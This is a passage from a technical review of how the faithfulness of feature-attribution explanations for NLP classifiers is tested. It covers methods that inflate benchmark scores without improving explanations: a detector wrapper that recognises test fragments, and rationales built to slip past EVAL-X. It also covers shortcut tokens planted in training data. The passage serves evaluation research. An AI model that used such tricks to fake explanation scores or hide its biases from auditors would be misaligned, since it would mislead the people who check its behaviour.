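The "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, described earlier, were meant to make altered inputs less unfamiliar. In the version used for decoder-only models, each token's importance score is the probability that its vector is kept, and the other vectors are set to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that an attribution method can appear to identify better evidence by giving every token a high score, because more of the text is then kept. The table shows their results for a Llama model on film reviews. Higher sufficiency is better here, unlike in ERASER. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention.

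| Attribution method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the experiment, simply by keeping more words.

Huang and Chan's solution is to make every method keep the same share of the text on average. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over all $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

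$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose a method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which keeps one word on average. If the target is 40% of the text, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The scores become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps 1.6 words on average and leaves the ranking unchanged.

After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, but on comprehensiveness they still did better than three of the eight attribution methods on Llama. Most methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the top words badly.

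Their correction makes comparisons between attribution methods fairer, but they acknowledge that the altered vectors may still differ from those of natural text. Zero vectors were also among the less successful replacements in Hase and colleagues' experiments on BERT.

### Correcting the output

Another repair adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model itself. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) start from the observation that removal often pushes predictions towards one particular label. In their example, a brain-scan classifier switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible.

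They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on intact and on altered inputs. To correct it, they replace the model's raw label scores $z$ on an altered input with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction on the intact input as often as possible. This takes far less computation than retraining and requires only the model's scores for each label, so it can work for some models available only through an online service. They tested the correction on medical images, medical tables and, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, medical exam questions. It consistently reduced the bias, often by as much as methods that require more computation.

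The correction treats every change in the prediction as an error to undo, even when the prediction changed because the deleted words mattered. Because it applies one simple formula to all inputs, it can mostly remove only a general bias towards certain labels and cannot fix a strange response to a particular fragment.

### Counting only the interventions a model was trained on

All these repairs are meant to make removal tests valid for more models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead defines faithfulness so that only interventions covered by the model's training count as tests. Under this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary classifier neither confirms nor refutes faithfulness, because the classifier was not trained on texts with deletions.

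Guide Labs, the company behind the proposal, built a language model called Steerling-8B to meet the requirement. The model learned to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. This extends masking from fine-tuning to pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns language in general. A token's importance is how much the model's raw score for an output word falls when a mask replaces that token. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model's design has other unusual features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

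Under the definition, researchers must state which changes their claims cover, and they must exclude results that arise because a model was not trained on masked text. This rules out most removal tests on existing models, including commercial ones that outsiders cannot retrain. However, the excluded results may be the ones needed to predict how a deployed model will behave on damaged text.

Training a model on masks also doesn't make masking a word equivalent to removing it. Steerling-8B learned to predict hidden words from their surroundings, so it treats a mask as a word that is present but unknown. If a mask replaces *great* in "This movie is great. I love it.", such a model can infer from the second sentence that the hidden word was probably favourable. Testing how it would treat a review that never had a word there requires another intervention, such as rewriting the review so that it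 reads naturally without the word.

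## Experiments that raise the scores without improving the explanation

Cutting the rationale out of a text usually makes it different enough from ordinary text for software to tell the two apart. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used this difference to raise ERASER's scores without changing the explanations. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it.

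### A wrapper around the model

Hsia and colleagues took ordinary BERT classifiers and added a detector, a second BERT model that identifies the kind of text it receives. With two labels, positive and negative, the detector has five possible answers: an ordinary text, a rationale alone for either label, or the text left after removing the rationale for either label. To train it, they made two versions of every training text, one with only the top 10% of tokens according to an attribution method and one with the rest. They trained a new detector for each combination of classifier and attribution method.

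A wrapper then sets the output according to the detector's answer:

- For an ordinary text, it returns the original classifier's output unchanged.
- For a rationale alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the label that the rationale supports.
- For a text without its rationale, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

In their example, a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and the rationale is "like acting is great".

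| | Full text | Rationale alone | Rationale removed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| With the wrapper | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Both scores reach the best values possible for a text with a confidence of 0.7. But ordinary reviews still get the same predictions, and attention highlights the same words, because the same network processes them. Hsia and colleagues report that the detectors correctly identified 99% of ordinary texts. The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets.

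LIME's explanations are less certain to stay the same, because LIME uses incomplete copies of the input and the detector could mistake some of them for test fragments. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used a similar wrapper to stop LIME from identifying a sensitive feature that a model relied on.

Hsia and colleagues reverse ERASER's sign for sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. With their signs, the sum of the two scores is:

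$$\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\right] + \left[m(r)_j - m(x)_j\right] = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

The confidence on the full text cancels out, leaving one probability minus another, which cannot exceed 1. In ERASER's sign convention, this limit applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and the wrapped classifier in the example reaches it. The results below use the same convention, so lower sufficiency is better.

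| Dataset | Rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| | Random | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
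| FEVER | LIME | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| | Random | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

On film reviews, comprehensiveness had much more room to improve than sufficiency. Removing the rationale still left the original classifier with an average confidence of 78%, far above the ideal of 0%. With the rationale alone, its confidence averaged 86%, fairly close to the ideal of 100%. The scores fall short of the theoretical limit mainly because the detectors make mistakes. Their accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%.

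With the wrapper, random rationales get higher comprehensiveness scores than LIME's rationales do without it. The exact figures for random rationales on film reviews are doubtful, both because Hsia and colleagues report identical ones for BoolQ and because they don't match the average confidences reported for film reviews. The same effect appears on MultiRC and FEVER.

These results also suggest that comparing each score with a random baseline, as DeYoung and colleagues did, can expose the inflation. With the wrapper, LIME's lead over random rationales shrinks from 0.21 to 0.02 on MultiRC and disappears on FEVER, so the wrapped scores reveal little about LIME. This check may not catch someone who trains a detector to recognise only the fragments left by a favoured attribution method.

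The wrapper works only if the detector can recognise test fragments, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when altered texts look natural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires training on altered texts for a valid removal test, but this training is not enough to prevent the trick, because Hsia and colleagues trained their detectors on such texts. The test's validity also depends on what the model learned to do with them.

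### Rationales that encode the label

Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a test for a different flaw called label encoding. In label encoding, a select-then-predict model's choice of inputs reveals its answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced the test in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They trained a select-then-predict model, L2X, to identify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. Its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit that well. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

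Jethani and colleagues proved that the best strategy for a model trained to select features can be to select at most one and use its position as a code for the label. This holds when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the training penalises each selected feature.

EVAL-X tests the rationale on a separate evaluator model that has had no chance to learn the code. The evaluator learns to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature is masked with a probability of one half. This masking doesn't depend on the content, so the pattern of gaps gives no clue to the label. The trained evaluator then receives only the features in the rationale. On the single pixels selected by L2X, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining a model on the selected features, as ROAR does, would not reveal the problem,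 because the new model could also learn the code.

They also used random masking to train the predictor in their own select-then-predict model, REAL-X. Its accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and the evaluator's accuracy on its rationales was 86.7%. Two radiologists then compared four models' rationales on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. This is evidence that the rationales contained medically useful information. EVAL-X similarly measures whether a rationale supports the correct label, and a rationale can do that even if the original model relied on something else.

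Hsia and colleagues exploited this gap using film reviews. They counted a rationale as detected if the evaluator's performance was more than 10% below the classifier's. They built each rationale from the words in the review that were most characteristic of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, against 92.5% for the classifier, just high enough to escape detection. With 100 words it was 92.4%. With one word it was only 61.5%, so EVAL-X would have detected those rationales.

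Someone with access to the evaluator can do better by trying the words one at a time and choosing any that makes the evaluator return the desired label. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator from different random seeds and used their votes to choose the words. These rationales went undetected when they were 50 words or longer.

EVAL-X's good scores for the word-frequency rationales are partly justified, because a word such as *great* does help to predict that a review is positive. But the word-frequency procedure would have chosen the same words for any classifier that gave the review the same label, so they show nothing about how this classifier reached its decision.

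*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more precisely. A rationale encodes the label if knowing which features the method selected helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows their values. Its example uses three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label has a 90% chance of matching $a$ when $c$ is 1, and of matching $b$ when $c$ is 0. An explanation method reveals $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never reveals $c$.

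Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label with 70% accuracy:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

Someone who also knows that the method selected $a$ can work out that $c$ is 1, and so reaches 90%. The additional 20 points come from the selection itself. EVAL-X does not count them, but it still scores this method higher than one that always reveals $c$, which alone predicts the label only half the time.

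Puli and colleagues prove that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label. However, rationales are usually short, and a short rationale may be unable to reach that score. In that case, a rationale that encodes the label can score higher than one that does not. The proof is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' attack, because the rationales in that attack only had to stay within 10% of the classifier's performance.

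Their replacement for EVAL-X, called STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information carried by the selection itself. With a large enough penalty, every encoding rationale scores below every non-encoding one, provided that the models used to estimate the score are accurate. They tested the 2024 language model Llama 3 on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Some reviews went on to say that the two adjectives should be swapped. They asked Llama 3 to judge the film from the review and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which one applied. These rationales scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 that a rationale with no information would get.

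### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Hsia and colleagues raised ERASER's scores by changing the model, whereas Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, kept the model fixed and searched for the explanation with the best score. They call a measure solvable if a researcher can define the explanation as whatever maximises the measure and then find it. Some measures already have a known solution. For example, leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of deleting them, so it gets the best possible result on a measure of how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the label.

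For ERASER's measures, Zhou and Shah maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the same quantity that Hsia and colleagues later showed cannot exceed 1. They used a RoBERTa classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Nineteen words have about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, too many to check, so they used beam search:

1. Try each word in the top position and calculate its contribution to the score.
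2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Extend each partial ranking with every remaining word, and again keep the 100 best.
4. Repeat until every word has a position.

This is possible because the scores depend only on how the words are ranked and are summed over the removal steps, so a partial ranking has a partial score.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
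|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking at a time took 0.4 seconds and still gave better scores than LIME.

Zhou and Shah tested whether these explanations merely exploited the formula. They deleted words in ranked order until the label changed. This took 25.2% of the words with the search's rankings, the lowest share of any method, and 28.1% with LIME's. A word might also rank highly because the model reacts oddly to one particular fragment, in which case small changes to the ranking should ruin the score. To check this, they added random noise to the rankings. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other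 methods but remained the highest. On texts with planted words that determined the label, the search did about as well as established methods.

They found little sign of harmful overfitting and recommended beam search as an explanation method in its own right. They see solvability as a merit because, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, researchers have no reason to design methods on other principles and hope for good scores. Others have since optimised faithfulness measures directly. For example, DeepFaith, a system described by Shanklin and colleagues, trains an explainer using ten of them.

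The evidence for this view comes from only one classifier and short sentences. The main checks on overfitting also deleted words, so they cannot show whether the search exploits the model's reactions to broken text in general. Hase and colleagues, who had also searched for high-scoring rationales, recommended searching on models trained to handle broken text.

Zhou and Shah's own argument also weakens the case for treating a high score as proof of quality. They point out that any explanation method can serve as a measure if researchers score other explanations by how closely they match its output. LIME would get a perfect score on a LIME-based measure, but that would not be evidence that LIME is faithful. Similarly, beam search's high comprehensiveness score shows only that it is good at finding words whose deletion lowers the model's confidence.

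### Different limits for different models

Scores can also be higher for one model than another simply because the models combine words differently. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two toy models, each of which has four features and outputs 1 when all four are present:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

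Either feature of a pair is enough in the first model ($\lor$ means "or"), while both are necessary in the second ($\land$ means "and"). The best ranking for the first model removes $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in turn. The output falls by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 from its starting value, for an AOPC of 0.6. The best ranking for the second model removes one feature from each pair first. The output falls by 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.925.

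The worst possible ranking scores 0.325 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so the second model's worst explanation scores higher than the first model's best. Comparing raw scores between these models would not show which model's explanations are better.

Edin and colleagues' correction, Normalized AOPC, measures where a score falls between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

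$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

With this correction, the best ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0 for both toy models. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues estimate them with a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah's. A 100-word text took about a minute with BERT, and a 512-token text took about ten. Keeping five partial rankings was enough for most datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000.

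They tested the correction on twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the same order.

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.89 | 0.90 |
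| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG News articles | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The ranking of attribution methods mostly stayed the same, so comparing them within one model is fairly safe. The ranking of models changed a great deal on AG News and much less on the three review datasets, although for sufficiency it also changed considerably on two of those three, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.47.

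Some differences between models remained after the correction. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model processes text in a way that violates the attribution methods' assumptions, such as that words act independently.

They recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seeds. The same concern applies to studies that remeasure a model's explanations after changing the model, such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. If a raw score falls after an attention layer is removed, the explanations may have become less faithful, or the highest attainable score may have fallen.

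### When nobody is gaming the scores

One reply to Hsia and colleagues is that a measure can be useful even if someone could cheat on it. DeYoung and colleagues compared attribution methods on classifiers they trained in the ordinary way, without a detector. The wrapper experiment does not show that anyone inflated those results. Hsia and colleagues raised the scores by changing the classifier, which a researcher who compares LIME with attention on somebody else's model cannot do.

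*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formally defines a measure as gameable if a model can score well on it even when what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what affects its answers. One test inserts a word such as *secretly* into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. A model can get a perfect score on this test by mentioning every word of the input in every explanation. But mentioning the inserted word is still some evidence of faithfulness if the explanation is short and the model isn't gaming the test.

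Hsia and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to encourage people to improve their scores, and that trying to do so within the rules is not mere gaming. They compare ERASER with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision. On ERASER, a simple wrapper can produce near-optimal scores without any such advance. They conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, but leave open the possibility of better measures.

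Their objection is strongest when the person reporting a score also controls the model or has an interest in the result. They warn that, in the worst case, someone could create a fake attribution method that hides a model's biases and still scores well. Scores can also change without any intent to deceive. Counterfactual Training, for example, lowered comprehensiveness by changing how models handle incomplete texts. A researcher who trains several models and keeps the one with the best score may just be choosing the model that reacts most strongly to incomplete texts.

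Zhou and Shah give one reason why these measures are so easy to optimise. An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with correct answers that the model does not have. Comprehensiveness is calculated from only the text, the model and the explanation. Whoever produces the explanation has all three, so they can calculate the score in advance and adjust the explanation to raise it. A test that is harder to exploit needs correct answers hidden from the explanation method, such as a record of which words researchers planted in the training data to determine the label.

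## Tests against features known to drive the prediction

To know which words a model relies on, researchers can insert an invented word into the training texts, make it determine the label, and train the model until its predictions follow the word. If an attribution method then ranks the word low, the method has missed something the model used.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why such a check is useful. It compares four common methods for explaining a BERT classifier's prediction on a sentence that mentioned *eastwood*. One gradient method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, LIME and another gradient method gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate actors' names with labels would not know which method to trust.

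### Planting a shortcut

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a rule that links certain tokens to the label, using tokens that never occur in the real data.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
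4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.
5. Rank the tokens of these texts with each attribution method, and see whether the planted ones come out on top.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. In the single-token rule, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first sets the label. The two-token rules imitate shortcuts in real data. For example, when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", classifiers trained on reviews from the website IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review, although a 3 by itself gives no information about the film.

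They applied each rule to three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. This gave nine test cases for each of two model types, BERT and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). On texts with planted tokens, every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on mixed data had therefore learned the shortcut. They could also still do the original task, since average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

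These checks are weaker for the two-token rules, because every text in the planted test set contains both tokens and no text in the ordinary test set contains either. A model that relied on #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would pass. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the two tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but their accuracy figures cannot show whether every model learned to use both.

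### Which methods found the planted tokens

Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks in its top k, where k is the number of planted tokens. Suppose a sentence contains two planted tokens, and a method ranks them 1st and 11th. Only one of the top two tokens is planted, so precision is 0.5. A second measure, rank, is the position of the last planted token in the ranking, which here is 11.

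Several of the methods differ only in how they turn a gradient into a score. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the token's vector. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The mean is their average, so positive and negative entries cancel. A token with the gradient (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5 and a mean of −0.5. A token with the gradient (1, 1) has an L2 norm of about 1.4 and a mean of 1, so the two methods rank these tokens in opposite orders. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient entry by the matching entry in the token's vector and adds up the results.

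The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets. Random scores reach 0.10 at most.

| Model | Attribution method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| | Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
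| | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| | Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| | Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the L2 norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine cases. Some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it is never negative and so cannot show which label a word supports. On the LSTM, its precision was about 0.5 in the six two-token cases, which usually means it found one token and missed the other. For the ordered pair in IMDB reviews, a reader would have to go down the ranking to the 50th token on average to find both.

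Gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTMs but failed on BERT. Even on the LSTMs, its score was no longer perfect for two-token rules, and its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on IMDB.

On the Wikipedia comments, at least, the L2 norm's precision of 0.54 probably means that it missed a token the LSTMs needed, not that the LSTMs ignored the context token. Integrated gradients had a precision of 0.95 there, and a version of LIME that deletes words had 0.96. These two methods work very differently, so they are unlikely to have both ranked an unused token at the top.

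Small changes to a method's settings also had large effects. For the single-token shortcut in IMDB reviews, the precision of integrated gradients on BERT was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.28 with a baseline of padding tokens. LIME's precision depended on how it removed words. For the token-in-context rule on SST2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 when it replaced them with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's inputs during fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. If so, unfamiliar inputs are a problem for attribution methods that remove words as well as for tests that remove words.

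These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between the L2 norm and the mean on BERT is far too large for this limitation to matter.

### Comparison with ERASER's ranking

In ERASER's baseline results, LIME beat gradients on comprehensiveness and sufficiency on almost every dataset. On shortcuts planted in BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was about as good as LIME for single tokens and better for pairs, while the mean of the gradient was far worse than LIME throughout. The ERASER paper calls its method "simple gradients", which could mean either variant. Its classifier also had an LSTM on top of BERT, and gradients were much less reliable on LSTMs. The two rankings are therefore compatible, but a claim such as "LIME is more faithful than gradients" is too vague to test unless the gradient variant and the model are specified.

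Precision depends only on the first one or two tokens in a ranking, whereas ERASER's averaged scores depend on all the tokens ranked in the top half of the text. LIME also resembles a removal test, which may help it less in finding planted tokens than on ERASER's scores.

Bastings and colleagues did not compute ERASER's scores, but their design implies that comprehensiveness would often give a low score to the correct rationale. Suppose that #1 appears in a favourable review and the model's confidence in the positive label is 0.99. Deleting #1 might lower the confidence only to 0.97, so the planted token's comprehensiveness would be 0.02. In an unfavourable review, deleting #1 might lower the confidence from 0.99 to 0.03, for a comprehensiveness of 0.96. Because the planted labels are random, the token agrees with the rest of the text in about half of the reviews in a balanced dataset. In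 those reviews, a rationale consisting of the token that decides the label would score close to zero.

This is the either-word problem from the earlier toy model occurring in a trained network. It also means the answer key may be incomplete, since in a favourable review the model may be using the ordinary words as well as #1. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on texts in which the planted token always contradicted the original label, and the attribution methods did about as well as before.

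### Making the planted feature necessary

A model may not use a feature that predicts the label perfectly, because other features may predict it just as well. Some early tests overlooked this. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built image datasets designed so that they would know how much each part of a picture mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that a model trained to classify backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even when an object in the foreground also predicted the label. The test would then count an attribution method as wrong for correctly ignoring the object.

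Their solution is to spoil the original labels before planting anything. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this ceiling is 50%. A model that scores much higher on a large test set must be using the planted feature. The same ceiling applies to the planted texts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, since models trained on the original data scored 50% on them.

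Zhou and colleagues tried this on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article (*a*, *an* or *the*) to *the* in positive reviews and to *a* in negative ones. A recurrent network with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Ten further training runs gave similar results.

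In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. One network focused its attention entirely on the articles that mattered. When Zhou and colleagues trained it ten more times, accuracy stayed above 97% but the attention pattern did not persist, so a single training run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about attention.

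The result is better evidence about how well attention shows which words mattered than about what attention does inside the network. This network mixed information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so attention to *beer* in "the beer" may have carried information about *the*. A reader who sees *beer* highlighted will still draw the wrong conclusion about which word mattered. Serrano and Smith had found attention to be the weakest guide to importance in networks that mix information this way.

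Zhou and colleagues also tested select-then-predict models, the kind that ERASER exempted from its faithfulness scores. When all the articles in a review matched the label, the models selected almost exactly the right words, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of every review. When only half of the articles predicted the label, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included some random ones and left out some predictive ones. The 2016 design was the worse of the two they tried. These rationales were faithful in ERASER's sense, but they included words that didn't help predict the label and that, according to Zhou and colleagues, the predictor ignored.

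A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. In a related experiment on bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues added a watermark to only one class, so that its absence indicated the other class. Attribution methods often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence. Removal tests on text also miss reliance on absent words, because they can only delete words that are present.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen attribution method before using it to explain a model they care about. To do this, developers train a separate model that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method finds that feature.

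### Weaker and more natural shortcuts

Tokens such as #0 are easy to detect because they occur only where they were inserted, always determine the label, and appear in thousands of training texts. Real shortcuts are usually ordinary words that only make a label more likely. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses wholly synthetic tasks, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real data, but defends them as a laboratory check to run before deployment. Failing such a check is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still miss subtler features.

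Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made the planted feature more realistic. They used actors' names in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify them. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they occurred in just 0.3% of the training data. To verify that the model used the names, Eshuijs and colleagues swapped them in the test reviews:

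| Reviews | Accuracy with the original name | With the name from positive reviews | With the name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names occurred in 1% of the training data, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. When they occurred in 0.1%, and only 80% of the reviews with a given name had the matching label, accuracy still fell by 4 points. Models can therefore rely on a shortcut to different degrees, and a good attribution method should reflect the degree. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) provides some evidence that methods can do this. In its tests on BERT, SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of other words, gave smaller scores to planted words that predicted the label less strongly.

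Eshuijs and colleagues then checked how well attribution scores separated a planted name from a random one in the same reviews. LIME did better than integrated gradients, as it had for most planted tokens in BERT. Their own method, which traces the output of certain attention heads (units within an attention layer) back to the tokens, was about as good as LIME by one measure and better by another. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

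Swapping one name for another leaves a natural sentence, so this test avoids the broken text that makes deletion hard to interpret. But the swap is still an intervention. Every experiment of this kind shows that a feature drives the prediction by changing the feature and observing that the prediction changes, and ERASER's scores rely on the same principle. Planted features therefore cannot independently prove that interventions reveal what a model uses.

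Tests against known features make the intervention much easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a model's training cover the altered inputs. The single-token experiments come close to meeting this condition because their training data contained both ordinary texts and texts with the token added. Eshuijs and colleagues also confirmed their answer by switching off the attention heads that responded to the names. The average drop caused by a misleading name then shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed.

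### Diagnosticity

Planted features mostly test attribution methods. To test the faithfulness measures themselves, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. For a measure $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction:

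$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the measure rates it as more faithful. Using this definition seems to require knowing which explanation is more faithful, and nobody knows that. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by taking $u$ from a real attribution method and making $v$ a set of random scores, which cannot reflect the model. They prove that if the probability that a pair is in the wrong order is below $\varepsilon$, the resulting estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

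They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The classifiers were BERT and a convolutional network, an older design that detects short word patterns. The faithful explanation in each pair came from LIME, from deleting one word at a time, or from variants of gradients and integrated gradients. The table gives the average diagnosticity of six measures and the average number of model runs each needs to score one explanation.

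| Measure | What it checks | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
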